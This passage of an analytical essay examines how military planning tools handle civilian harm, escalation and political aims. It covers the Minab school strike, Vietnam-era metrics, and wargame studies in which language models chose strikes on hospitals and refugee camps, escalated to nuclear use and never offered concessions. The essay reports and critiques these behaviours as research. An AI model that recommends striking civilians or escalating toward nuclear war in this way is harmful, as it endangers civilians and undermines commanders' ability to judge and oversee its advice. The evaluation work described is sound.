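|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on an open road | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Occupied building | 0.2 | 3.0 |

A strike on a building is five times as deadly as one on a vehicle, but in the official figures it looks less than half as deadly. Multiplying both figures by six doesn't change their order. A tool that relied on these records would steer commanders toward buildings to protect civilians, and the next year's official count would appear to confirm its advice.

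A command gains by not looking very hard for civilian deaths, whereas units in Vietnam gained by finding more enemy bodies. If a tool's rating depends on low civilian deaths, the people who run it have the same incentive as the command. Someone else should therefore do the count, include outside reports, and give a range. In the example of the Islamic State war, a staff could run the tool once with the official figure and once with the Airwars figure. If the recommended plan changes, the commander needs to know before choosing.

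### Civilian deaths as a military cost

Civilian harm may make military success less likely. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) tested whether civilian casualties lead to more insurgent violence later. They compared detailed data across time, place and the gender of the victims.

The design helps separate several explanations. If civilian deaths worked mainly as propaganda, an errant air strike in one area should raise violence elsewhere too. If they changed what civilians told the troops, or how many fighters the insurgents could field, violence should shift soon afterwards. Condra and colleagues found neither pattern in Afghanistan. Violence rose later, in the areas where the casualties had occurred, which fits with people near the victims joining or helping the insurgency for revenge. They concluded that reducing harm to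 civilians might help counterinsurgent forces there reduce insurgent recruitment.

They found no similar reaction in Iraq, and suggest that the limits on insurgent violence may vary greatly between conflicts. If weapons or organisers are scarce, for instance, more volunteers won't produce more attacks. Civilian casualties were not randomly assigned, so some unmeasured change in a district could have affected both the casualties and the later attacks. Still, the Afghan result is hard to dismiss, because revenge would produce the delay and the local pattern, and a general worsening of the war would not obviously do so.

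A planner could add these later attacks to the objective, so that each expected civilian death lowers a plan's score even if the formula counts only military results. That would be better than leaving them out, but a simulation that stops after two weeks would record the benefit of a strike and miss the later attacks. A coefficient from Afghanistan also has no clear meaning in an air war against a state. Relying on it is dangerous because, on the Iraqi evidence, a tool that penalized civilian deaths only for the attacks they cause would not penalize them at all. The military harm should be a separate entry, in addition to the legal and moral harm.

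### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Just Security says the attack came between about 10:00 and 10:45, during lessons, and identifies the missiles as Tomahawks, which are US Navy cruise missiles. After the first of three strikes, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room and called their parents, and the second strike hit that room.

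O'Connor puts the number of civilians killed at 156, including 120 children. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and there is no final count. US officials have confirmed to several news organisations that the United States was involved, but the administration has not directly accepted responsibility. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

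The best-supported explanation is that the building's label was out of date, and had been since 2019 or earlier. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed the building as part of a military installation, and that officers at Central Command used that data to make target coordinates without checking current imagery. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The people preparing the strike never saw the analyst's note because it was in a system that wasn't connected to the one they used.

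AI's role is less certain. In March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Later reports gave the software a larger role. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists three causes that the unreleased Pentagon review reportedly named: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site, but adds that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

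These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. Software can recommend striking a building because a database lists it as military, and an officer can approve the strike for the same reason. Both rely on the same record, so the officer's approval is hardly an independent check, and if the record is wrong, they make the same error.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound explained the damage. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. If the mission is right about the aim point, collateral damage estimation may have offered no protection, because planners look for civilians around the target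 and assume that the file identifies the target itself correctly. With the school listed as a naval building, the expected number of dead children would have been zero. A strike expected to kill no civilians incurs no penalty, however heavily civilian deaths are weighted, and passes every cut-off in the table above, including zero.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. AI could also help catch them. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school. Software is good at comparing old and new images. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Lewis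 complains that militaries seldom ask vendors for such features and so don't get them.

### Language models choosing targets

Minab involved a false belief about a building. A language model could also recommend a target that has been correctly identified as civilian, and Drinkall tested for this. The same model played all six fictional countries in a 14-turn crisis that turned into an air war. Each turn, a country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use ones such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian ones, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

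Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each strike on a dual-use or civilian target had a fixed number of expected deaths, which was the average death toll of three historical attacks on similar places. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, on a railway station as 30 and on a residential area as 221.

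| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The choice of model mattered more than the region. Only Llama and Gemini showed a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes, and the three models didn't differ reliably on dual-use targets. Average expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A staff that tests a tool with a single question would miss that rise.

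The share of simulations with a civilian strike makes the models seem more prone to such strikes than they were. In each simulation, six countries can take three actions each in each of 14 turns, for a total of up to 252. Choosing at random from the list of actions would produce about 42 civilian strikes, so even Llama, which averaged 3.47, mostly avoided them. It still chose a target such as a hospital or a refugee camp more than once in every hundred actions, which is far too often for a tool that a command consults all day. Drinkall tested no human players for comparison and acknowledges that a list in which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged aggression.

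The harm measure averages expected deaths across dual-use and civilian strikes, a flaw developers should avoid copying because it lets a model improve its score by attacking more bridges. One strike on a residential area gives an average of 221. Adding strikes on ten bridges lowers the average to about 25, although total expected deaths rise to 271. The measure also assigns no harm value to strikes on military targets, so attacking a weapons factory in a crowded city appears to endanger nobody. Totalling expected deaths across every strike would be better in both respects.

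Drinkall presents the numbers as a way to compare models and doesn't claim that they predict deaths in a real war. The comparison is another reason for a command to test a new language model before switching to it, since models can differ in how readily they propose striking civilians.

### A cost, a limit or a reason to ask

Consider three ways to destroy a missile launcher parked near offices, with invented figures.

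| Plan | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at noon | 95% | 12 |
| Large bomb at night | 90% | 4 |
| Small bomb at night | 70% | 1 |

If the tool subtracts a penalty for each death from a plan's chance of success, its choice depends on the size of the penalty. At half a percentage point per death it picks noon, at one percentage point the large bomb at night, and at ten the small one. An advantage of this approach is that every life saved improves the score, so the tool keeps looking for safer plans. But a valuable enough target can outweigh any number of deaths. The penalty also looks like a technical setting, and a programmer may end up choosing it.

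A hard limit prevents that. With a limit of ten, the tool can't choose noon however important the launcher is. But it ignores differences in the number of deaths below the limit. With a limit of 15, it would choose noon, which would cause eight more deaths than the large bomb at night, for five more points of success. Limits work better for prohibitions than for quantities. A tool should never propose a hospital or a school as a target on the grounds that the gain is large. Such places can lose their legal protection in some circumstances, but a person should have to establish that those circumstances apply.

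A threshold for expected civilian deaths that triggers human review leaves the judgment to someone who can consider the military advantage, as proportionality requires. The review fails if that person sees only the plan that triggered it. An officer shown only a plan to bomb at noon must decide whether 12 deaths are acceptable, without learning that the same bomb at night would probably kill four. Plans below the threshold may get no real scrutiny. Reviewers also need enough time for each case, which they may not have if the tool sends them hundreds a day.

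Both limits and triggers become less reliable when software searches for plans that pass. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans would each really kill 15 civilians, and the estimates are typically off by about 5 in either direction. About 160 of the plans will have estimates below 10 by luck. A human staff considering three plans will often have none of these among them, but a tool that searches all 1,000 will find them and present them as safe. Planners should therefore set the trigger well below the number of deaths they care about, and have someone estimate the chosen plan's civilian deaths again with different data.

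The three approaches do different jobs, so a tool can use all of them. It can exclude protected places from the targets it proposes, count expected civilian deaths against every remaining plan, and send a plan to a senior officer if those deaths exceed a fairly low number, along with the least harmful alternative. It should also keep a running total of civilian deaths for the campaign, with a separate threshold for review.

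None of that would have helped in Minab without a check on the target itself. The tool should show when someone last confirmed what each building on a list was, and it should hold back any target whose record is older than the latest imagery. After a strike, people outside the unit should find out who was there and compare their findings with the estimate.

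## Accounting for escalation

Escalation is an increase in a war's violence or geographic spread, or the use of new kinds of weapons. A planner can estimate the deaths from a bomb by studying the building and the people in it, but escalation depends on a decision the enemy has not yet made. A strike can go exactly as planned and still start a much larger war because the enemy government mistook its purpose. Leaving this risk out of a plan's score amounts to assuming that the enemy won't react.

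### Why escalation is hard to measure

Suppose Blue wants to bomb Red's coastal radars so that its aircraft can reach an island, and Red also uses those radars to watch for a nuclear attack. Blue's planners see a conventional strike with few casualties, but Red's leaders are losing their warning of incoming missiles and may conclude that a nuclear attack will follow. Blue can't predict what Red will conclude by measuring the damage more carefully, because the damage is the same whatever Red concludes.

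The two sides may not agree on what counts as escalation. In *Concepts and Models of Escalation*, a RAND study, Davis and Stan (1984) judged that Soviet planners treated chemical weapons more as a tactical choice than as a step comparable to nuclear use. Davis and Stan also expected American leaders to delay preparing for nuclear war for fear of provoking the Soviets, while Soviet leaders would prepare as soon as general war seemed likely. American leaders could easily have mistaken this precaution for a decision to attack.

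The historical record is little help in estimating the risk of nuclear escalation, because no war between two nuclear-armed states has ever turned nuclear. Suppose historians found 30 comparable crises, all of which ended without nuclear use. The true risk per crisis could still be nearly one in ten, as with the aircraft carriers that survived 30 simulated wars, or it could be one in ten thousand. If a nuclear war would kill ten million people, the expected deaths from one crisis could range from 1,000 to nearly a million, and a planning tool would have to use a single number between them.

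Governments also raise the risk of war on purpose. Blue might move bombers to a forward base to warn Red against invading the island. The move could prevent a war, or it could cause one if Red panics. A tool that deducts points for every increase in tension would never propose the move, while one that scores only whether Red backs down would propose it too often.

### Kahn's ladder

The best-known scale of escalation is the ladder that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965, which has 44 rungs and runs from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. Kahn marked thresholds between groups of rungs, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon, where both sides might recognise a reason to stop. The ladder gave planners a shared vocabulary and a reminder that there were many options between doing nothing and destroying cities.

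The rungs have an order but no measured distance between them. Rung 20 isn't twice as bad as rung 10, so averaging rungs or subtracting them from a plan's score has no clear meaning. Using a single ladder also assumes that both sides put the rungs in the same order. Davis and Stan treated the spread of a war to new regions separately from the kinds of weapons used, because one can substitute for the other. A government losing in Europe might attack in another region rather than use a nuclear weapon in Europe, and a single ladder has no obvious place for that choice.

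### Damage expectancy

Nuclear planners also used a measure that didn't require them to guess what the enemy was thinking. Damage expectancy is the probability that the weapons assigned to a target will damage it to a required level. For one weapon, planners multiply four probabilities:

damage expectancy = survives until launch × works × gets through the defences × damages the target on arrival.

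If the last three are each 90 percent and the weapon is certain to survive until launch, the result is about 73 percent. Two independent weapons raise it to about 93 percent, so a planner who must reach 90 percent will ask for two.

The calculation's accuracy depends on how it estimates damage. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the historian Lynn Eden describes how US planners calculated damage from blast and left out fire, although fires from a large nuclear weapon could devastate a much larger area. Planners considered fire too unpredictable to include. Eden argues that it was predictable enough, and traces the omission to an organisation that had built its expertise and routines around blast. In a hypothetical case where blast destroys everything within 5 kilometres and fire destroys everything within 8, the burned area is more than two and a half times as large as the blast area. Leaving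 out fire understates the deaths and can lead planners to assign a second weapon to a target that the first would have burned.

Including fire damage would correct the damage estimate but would still leave out the enemy's response. The formula also favours striking first. If Blue waits and an enemy attack destroys half of Blue's weapons, the first factor falls from 1 to 0.5 and damage expectancy drops from 73 to 36 percent. A tool set to maximise damage expectancy would recommend striking early in a crisis, and an enemy who knew that would have a reason to strike even earlier.

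### RAND's automated wargame

In the 1980s RAND tried to model the enemy's decision directly. Its Strategy Assessment Center built a wargame in which computer programs could stand in for the leaders of both superpowers. Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986) explain in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* that they built several rival versions of each side, called "Ivans" and "Sams", because nobody knew how the real leaders would behave.

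The analyst first wrote a short essay on one Ivan's world view, grand strategy, values and temperament, then filled in a checklist that included his willingness to use nuclear weapons. After sketching how this Ivan would think in a few key situations, the analyst wrote many if-then rules. Under one simple rule, Ivan treated a NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional war in Europe.

During the game, the program assessed the situation, revised its assumptions about the opponent and projected what might happen next. It combined many details into a few broad judgments, such as its prospects and risks, and used these to decide whether to escalate. It could also test a war plan in a simulation before acting. That simulation relied on the program's assumptions about its opponent, which could be wrong, so an Ivan could start a disaster because of a mistaken assumption.

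This was a much better account of escalation than a ladder or a damage table, because the same American action could produce different reactions from different Ivans. An officer who disagreed with a rule could also read it and change it. Davis and colleagues valued the resulting arguments, because two experts who seemed to disagree about nuclear use often disagreed about how plausible the situation was. Davis later used NATO's policy of flexible response in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (1989) to show that the rigour of writing such models could change fundamental views about escalation.

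The rules still had little evidence behind them. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that their field had no real experts, because there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars. Their main check was a set of small seminar games, which convinced them that the prototypes covered most of the issues that experienced participants thought important. Covering those issues doesn't establish that an Ivan would decide as Moscow would. The prototypes also needed to be more sensitive to the pace of events, failures of command and how each side saw the other, all of which could matter a great deal in a nuclear crisis.

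### Language models in simulated crises

A language model can play a national leader without anyone writing the rules first. Two studies from 2024 tested models that are now long out of date. Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries. All five escalated in some form, and Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports that the patterns were hard to predict and sometimes ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and responded strongly to changes in the scenario.

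In the fullest later experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each leader assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice in advance.

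The models chose from 30 actions based on Kahn's ladder. They saw a description of each action but not its score. Scores ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Returning to the start line scored 0, all-out conventional war 100, limited nuclear use 450 and a threat against major cities 850. The side that chose the higher-scoring action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

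At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95 percent of the games, and 850 or higher in 76 percent. For each model, the table gives the share of its 14 games in which it reached each level.

| Model | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne describes the 95 percent figure as the share of games with tactical nuclear use, but it may include games with only threats, because threatening a city scores higher on this ladder than using a small nuclear weapon. Claude often stopped at exactly 850, the score for that threat, and in one game described it as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne reports only three strategic threats made before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold, so the true figure is probably still very high, at least 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent.

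The ladder had eight conciliatory options, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but in about 650 decisions the models never chose one. The mildest action they chose was returning to the start line, which happened 45 times. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding would usually lose territory, and territory decided the winner. But this can't fully explain the result, because GPT-5.2 often held back while losing and still never offered even a symbolic concession.

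Three moves reached strategic nuclear war, two of them because of a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose an action scored 125 or higher, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. The opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 once chose a final nuclear warning, one rung below strategic nuclear war, and once chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, three rungs below it. The rule turned both into strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario whose prompt said that the side striking first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation.

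The accident rule is invented, but it shows that scoring only the actions a leader chooses misses the risk of accidental escalation. If each nuclear-level move carries a 10 percent risk of an accident, ten such moves carry a 65 percent chance of at least one. A plan that repeatedly goes to the brink and stops there is therefore far more dangerous than it looks when judged by the highest rung the leader intends to reach.

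In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models, and its median peak score was 175. In scenarios with one, it won 75 percent of its games, and its median peak rose to 900. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different stories, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Even so, a staff that tested a tool only on questions without a deadline could wrongly conclude that it was cautious.

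### The model or the game

Many commentators took Payne's results as a warning about what AI would do in a real crisis. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They think the models' escalation comes largely from the training texts. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it.

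League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the game instead. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute, and let the players set their own aims and write their own moves. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one state, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

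League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Unlike Payne's players, theirs had neither an assigned goal nor a menu of actions. Still, their second and third versions differed in the objective, which makes this the most relevant result for anyone specifying one. A planning tool always has a task, and "resolve the dispute on our terms" is much closer to a real one than "decide what you want". They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goal and the menu separately. That would be cheap, and a command could do the same with its own tool.

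### Changing the question

The largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses short questions instead of playing out a crisis. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, then put every version to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. Some of the team work for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes Thunderforge, but the team has released the scenarios and answers for others to check.

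In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use it in under 2 percent. Nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate clearly for three models, by at most about 8 percentage points.

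The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, most officers who ask once won't see that recommendation, and an officer who does see it won't know it was unusual. Consistency doesn't make a model safe, however, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

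A change of language can have an even larger effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last round of a fictional contest over a resource, with each model advising the only country that had nuclear weapons. Launching would win at once with no possible retaliation, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran the scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times for each model and situation.

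In one version, the model's country was already winning easily, so a launch was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 percent of the English runs, but in none of the Japanese ones. When neither side was ahead, it launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

Translation alone can't explain the difference. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude to reason in Japanese, Claude launched in 37 percent of runs, compared with 93 percent when told to reason in English. The instruction to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate, which was 40 percent in the original English runs. Claude brought up moral considerations more often in Japanese. In the original English runs, it launched in only one of the 13 where it used moral language, but in 11 of the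 other 17. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may be responsible, which is plausible but unproven. Whatever the reason, an American staff and a Japanese one could get opposite advice from the same model on the same question.

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested which facts most affect whether a model favors military intervention. The study varied seven facts in each of five stories about a possible intervention, producing 640 vignettes. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now obsolete model, scored each vignette 100 times from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

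| Change in the vignette | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| High domestic support | +25.6 |
| High chance of victory | +22.9 |
| Universal international condemnation | −8.9 |
| High military deaths | −7.6 |
| Severe economic shock | −6.5 |
| High civilian deaths | −5.7 |
| Closing window of opportunity | +1.1 |

Chupilkin finds it concerning that civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the four costs. But the vignettes compared at least 10,000 civilian deaths with at most 5,000, and at least 10,000 military deaths with at most 1,000. If those limits are treated as the actual numbers, the model deducted about 1.1 points per thousand extra civilian deaths and 0.8 per thousand extra military deaths, so civilian deaths had the larger effect per death. These figures describe how the model responded to particular pairs of numbers and aren't a fixed value per death.

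When Chupilkin repeated one story with other models, domestic support affected most models' scores, but average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A higher chance of victory even lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

### What the experiments say about real advice

Three of these experiments used GPT-5.2, so its results can be compared directly.

| Experiment | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
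|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation questions | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, final round | 93–100% of runs |

The units differ, and Payne's figures may include some threats. Even so, the table doesn't provide a single "nuclear use rate" for GPT-5.2 that would apply to a real crisis. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win and offered a victory with no downside, so a high launch rate partly reflects compliance with the prompt. Touchent framed the decision as a board game because several models had refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. A model may treat a move in a game differently from advice to a commander, but the refusals don't show what it would do inside a military system set up to answer such questions. None of these experiments tested a complete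 tool with a command's own instructions, documents and data.

Some of the variation may also be reasonable, since good advice might depend on the deadline a leader faces and on the country's nuclear doctrine. But asking the same question again, or asking for the reasoning in another language, shouldn't change the advice. Disagreements between repeated runs and between languages are therefore better evidence of unreliability than the dramatic endings of Payne's games. They matter even if no model ever faces a nuclear decision, because a tool that ranks conventional plans also has to judge how an enemy will react, and it may be just as unstable.

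### Four ways to specify escalation

The simplest way to account for escalation is to forbid the tool to propose certain actions, such as strikes on nuclear forces, early-warning radars or national leaders. An officer can check this constraint by reading the list of barred actions, but the list covers only what somebody thought to include. If it protects Red's radars but omits the power station that supplies them, a tool searching for the best plan may well propose striking the station, and Red would still lose its warning. Several permitted strikes in one night can also alarm an enemy more than a single forbidden one.

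Scoring actions on an escalation ladder covers more of them, but averaging the scores can mislead. On Payne's scale, one certain tactical nuclear strike scores 450. A plan with a 40 percent chance of all-out nuclear war, which scores 1,000, and a 60 percent chance of a return to the start line averages 400. A tool that minimised the average would choose the plan that risks all-out war. A developer could raise the top score to a million, but then every ranking would depend on tiny probabilities that nobody can know. A ladder is more useful for labelling plans. The tool can show the highest rung each plan might reach and leave the scores out of its total. *Understanding Escalation*, by Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, offers a framework for assessing the escalatory risk of specific US actions that draws on theory, history and the views of competitors. This framework suits such judgments better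 than a number does.

RAND's method of building several models of the adversary is the most informative because it shows which belief about the adversary a plan depends on. For the coastal radars, a staff might produce a table like this one. The figures here are invented.

| Plan | Chance of reaching the island | Risk of nuclear use if Red feels secure | Risk of nuclear use if Red fears a first strike |
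|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the radars | 85% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Jam them for one night | 70% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Fly around them | 55% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Bombing looks best if Red feels secure. But if Red fears a first strike, choosing bombing over jamming gains 15 percentage points and adds 7 points of nuclear risk, a trade few commanders would accept. Averaging the two columns would give bombing a nuclear risk of about 4 percent, which fits neither version of Red. Keeping the columns separate also helps the staff see what they need to find out, such as whether Red has satellites that would still warn it of an attack. The percentages are guesses, so the staff should check whether the ranking changes when they are several times higher or lower.

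Language models could help write many more Ivans than RAND's analysts had time for, and the agents the Air Force wants for its wargames will need something similar. But ten personas played by one model may share the same bias. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak many times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. Country specialists should write the main assumptions about each adversary as plain rules that others can dispute, and the staff should run the game with more than one model.

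The last option is to keep escalation out of the score and leave it to people. People also misread enemies, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with human players, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people would do better. But people can do things a ranking tool can't, such as calling the other government to explain what a strike is for, or asking their own leaders whether the island is worth the risk. They can only do this if they know a plan risks escalation. If the tool ranks the radar strike first on its military merits and its output leaves out Red's warning system, the commander may not know there is an escalation decision to make.

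## Measuring progress toward political ends

A war's political aims determine whether an island is worth risking nuclear war, and governments are often vague about those aims. One minister may want to reassure an ally and another to weaken a rival, and both may want something else by the second year. A measure, however, needs a fixed definition so that figures from different months can be compared. A planning tool will also keep optimizing for an old aim until somebody changes how it scores plans.

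Analysts in the Second World War largely avoided the problem of measuring progress toward political ends, because the Allies wanted total surrender and would know when they had it. Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and former Marine intelligence officer, describes how this changed in Korea and Vietnam in *Innovation in Operations Assessment*, a NATO volume edited by Williams, Bexfield and colleagues. When the Korean War became a stalemate in 1951, US officials spoke vaguely of bringing the enemy to the negotiating table and began to treat killing as progress. In Vietnam the aim was even less clear. The main complaint in a survey of more than 100 American generals involved in that war was the lack of clear strategic guidance from Washington. President Johnson's advisers tried to define success as an end to enemy hostility and, to a lesser extent, a South Vietnam that could look after itself, but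 the body count measured neither of these.

### One number for 12,000 hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) came closer to the political aim. The CIA and the Pentagon developed it to show how far the South Vietnamese government had progressed in pacification, the official term for securing and winning over the countryside. Mushen and Schroden report that it scored 11,000 to 13,000 hamlets a month on six factors. Some HES documents describe it as a measure of government control and others as a measure of popular support. A farmer who obeys the government because its soldiers are camped nearby is under its control but may well support the other side.

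American district advisers filled in the worksheets, and the system then reduced their answers to a single national figure.

| Step | Result | What a reader could no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser chose fixed answers about a hamlet | 18 indicators | The reasons for an answer, and whether the adviser had been there |
| The system grouped the indicators | Scores on six factors | Which indicators were guesses |
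| It combined the factors | One rating for the hamlet | Which factor was weak |
| It combined the hamlets | One national pacification figure | Where the weak hamlets were |

Suppose, in a simplified version, that each factor gets one to five points and a hamlet's rating is the average. A hamlet with a 3 on every factor is rated 3, and so is a hamlet with a 5 on three development factors and a 1 on three security factors. The second hamlet might have a new clinic but officials who don't dare to stay overnight. Suppose also that 6,000 of 12,000 hamlets gain 0.2 points, 1,000 hamlets along the main road to the capital lose a full point, and the rest don't change. The national average rises by about 0.02 points. Saigon reported changes as small as a hundredth of a percentage point.

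The worksheets were unreliable to begin with. A district could have from 50 to more than 200 hamlets. Connable calculates that an adviser who spent one day on each hamlet and did nothing else could cover 30 a month, but advisers also had to support combat operations and guard their own compounds. Many rated hamlets they had never seen. Lowering a rating could bring an investigation, so it was safest to leave ratings unchanged or raise them slightly. If enough advisers did that, the national figure would gradually rise regardless of conditions in the villages.

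The share of the countryside rated as pacified rose slowly and steadily from 1967 to 1972, when it passed 90 percent. Connable acknowledges that nobody can prove how common invented ratings were, and some of the improvement was probably real. But advisers reported that the Viet Cong quietly controlled many hamlets with top ratings, and that spending a night in some of them could be deadly. Even accurate hamlet ratings would have had little bearing on whether the South could stop the tanks of North Vietnam's regular army, which conquered it in 1975.

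The local ratings were more useful than the total. In Kien Hoa province, they were less favorable than the 9th Division's body count. Kalyvas and Kocher, whom Connable quotes, later called HES the only systematic local database of a civil war on such a scale.

Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon office that analysed these figures, admitted the faults of the body count in a later book, *War Without Fronts*. According to Mushen and Schroden, however, he mostly blamed poor data and analysis, and still believed that systems analysis could be a workable way to assess a counterinsurgency.

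Thayer belonged to the Systems Analysis office that caught the command overstating enemy deaths. Even Connable, a severe critic, considers the office's detailed studies of particular local problems its most relevant work. An analyst can check a claim about one province against what people there report. Better data would have helped much less with the national figure, because nobody had settled how a pacified countryside would end the war. Connable also finds little evidence that Thayer's reports influenced major decisions, though their readers may be partly to blame.

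### Planning from the effect

Effects-based planning tried to connect military action to political results. Planners start with the political result they want, ask what the enemy would have to do or be unable to do, and work back to an action. In a simplified version of the 1991 Gulf War, the desired result is that Iraq leaves Kuwait. Iraq will leave if its army can't fight, the army can't fight without orders, and orders depend on electricity and telephones. So aircraft attack the power stations and telephone exchanges first.

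David Deptula, then a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, was the principal planner of the air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, and his first attack plan had a column labelled "effects". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013) recounts that coalition aircraft struck about 150 sets of targets on the first day, and that the Iraqis shut down some power plants to keep them from being bombed. A count of destroyed power plants would have missed those shutdowns. After 38 days of bombing, a ground offensive finished the war in four days, with far fewer coalition casualties than planners had predicted. This effects-based approach spread because it seemed to offer victory with fewer losses and gave analysts something to measure at every link in the chain of effects.

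Some links are less certain than others. Suppose a planner is 95 percent sure that the bombs will cut the power, 80 percent sure that this will silence the enemy's headquarters, 50 percent sure that the army will then stop fighting and 30 percent sure that its government will then accept terms. The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. Satellites and intercepted signals can confirm the first two links within hours, so a staff can have excellent figures for the links it was already most sure of. The Gulf War was a favourable case because its political aim, getting Iraqi troops out of Kuwait, was unusually easy to observe.

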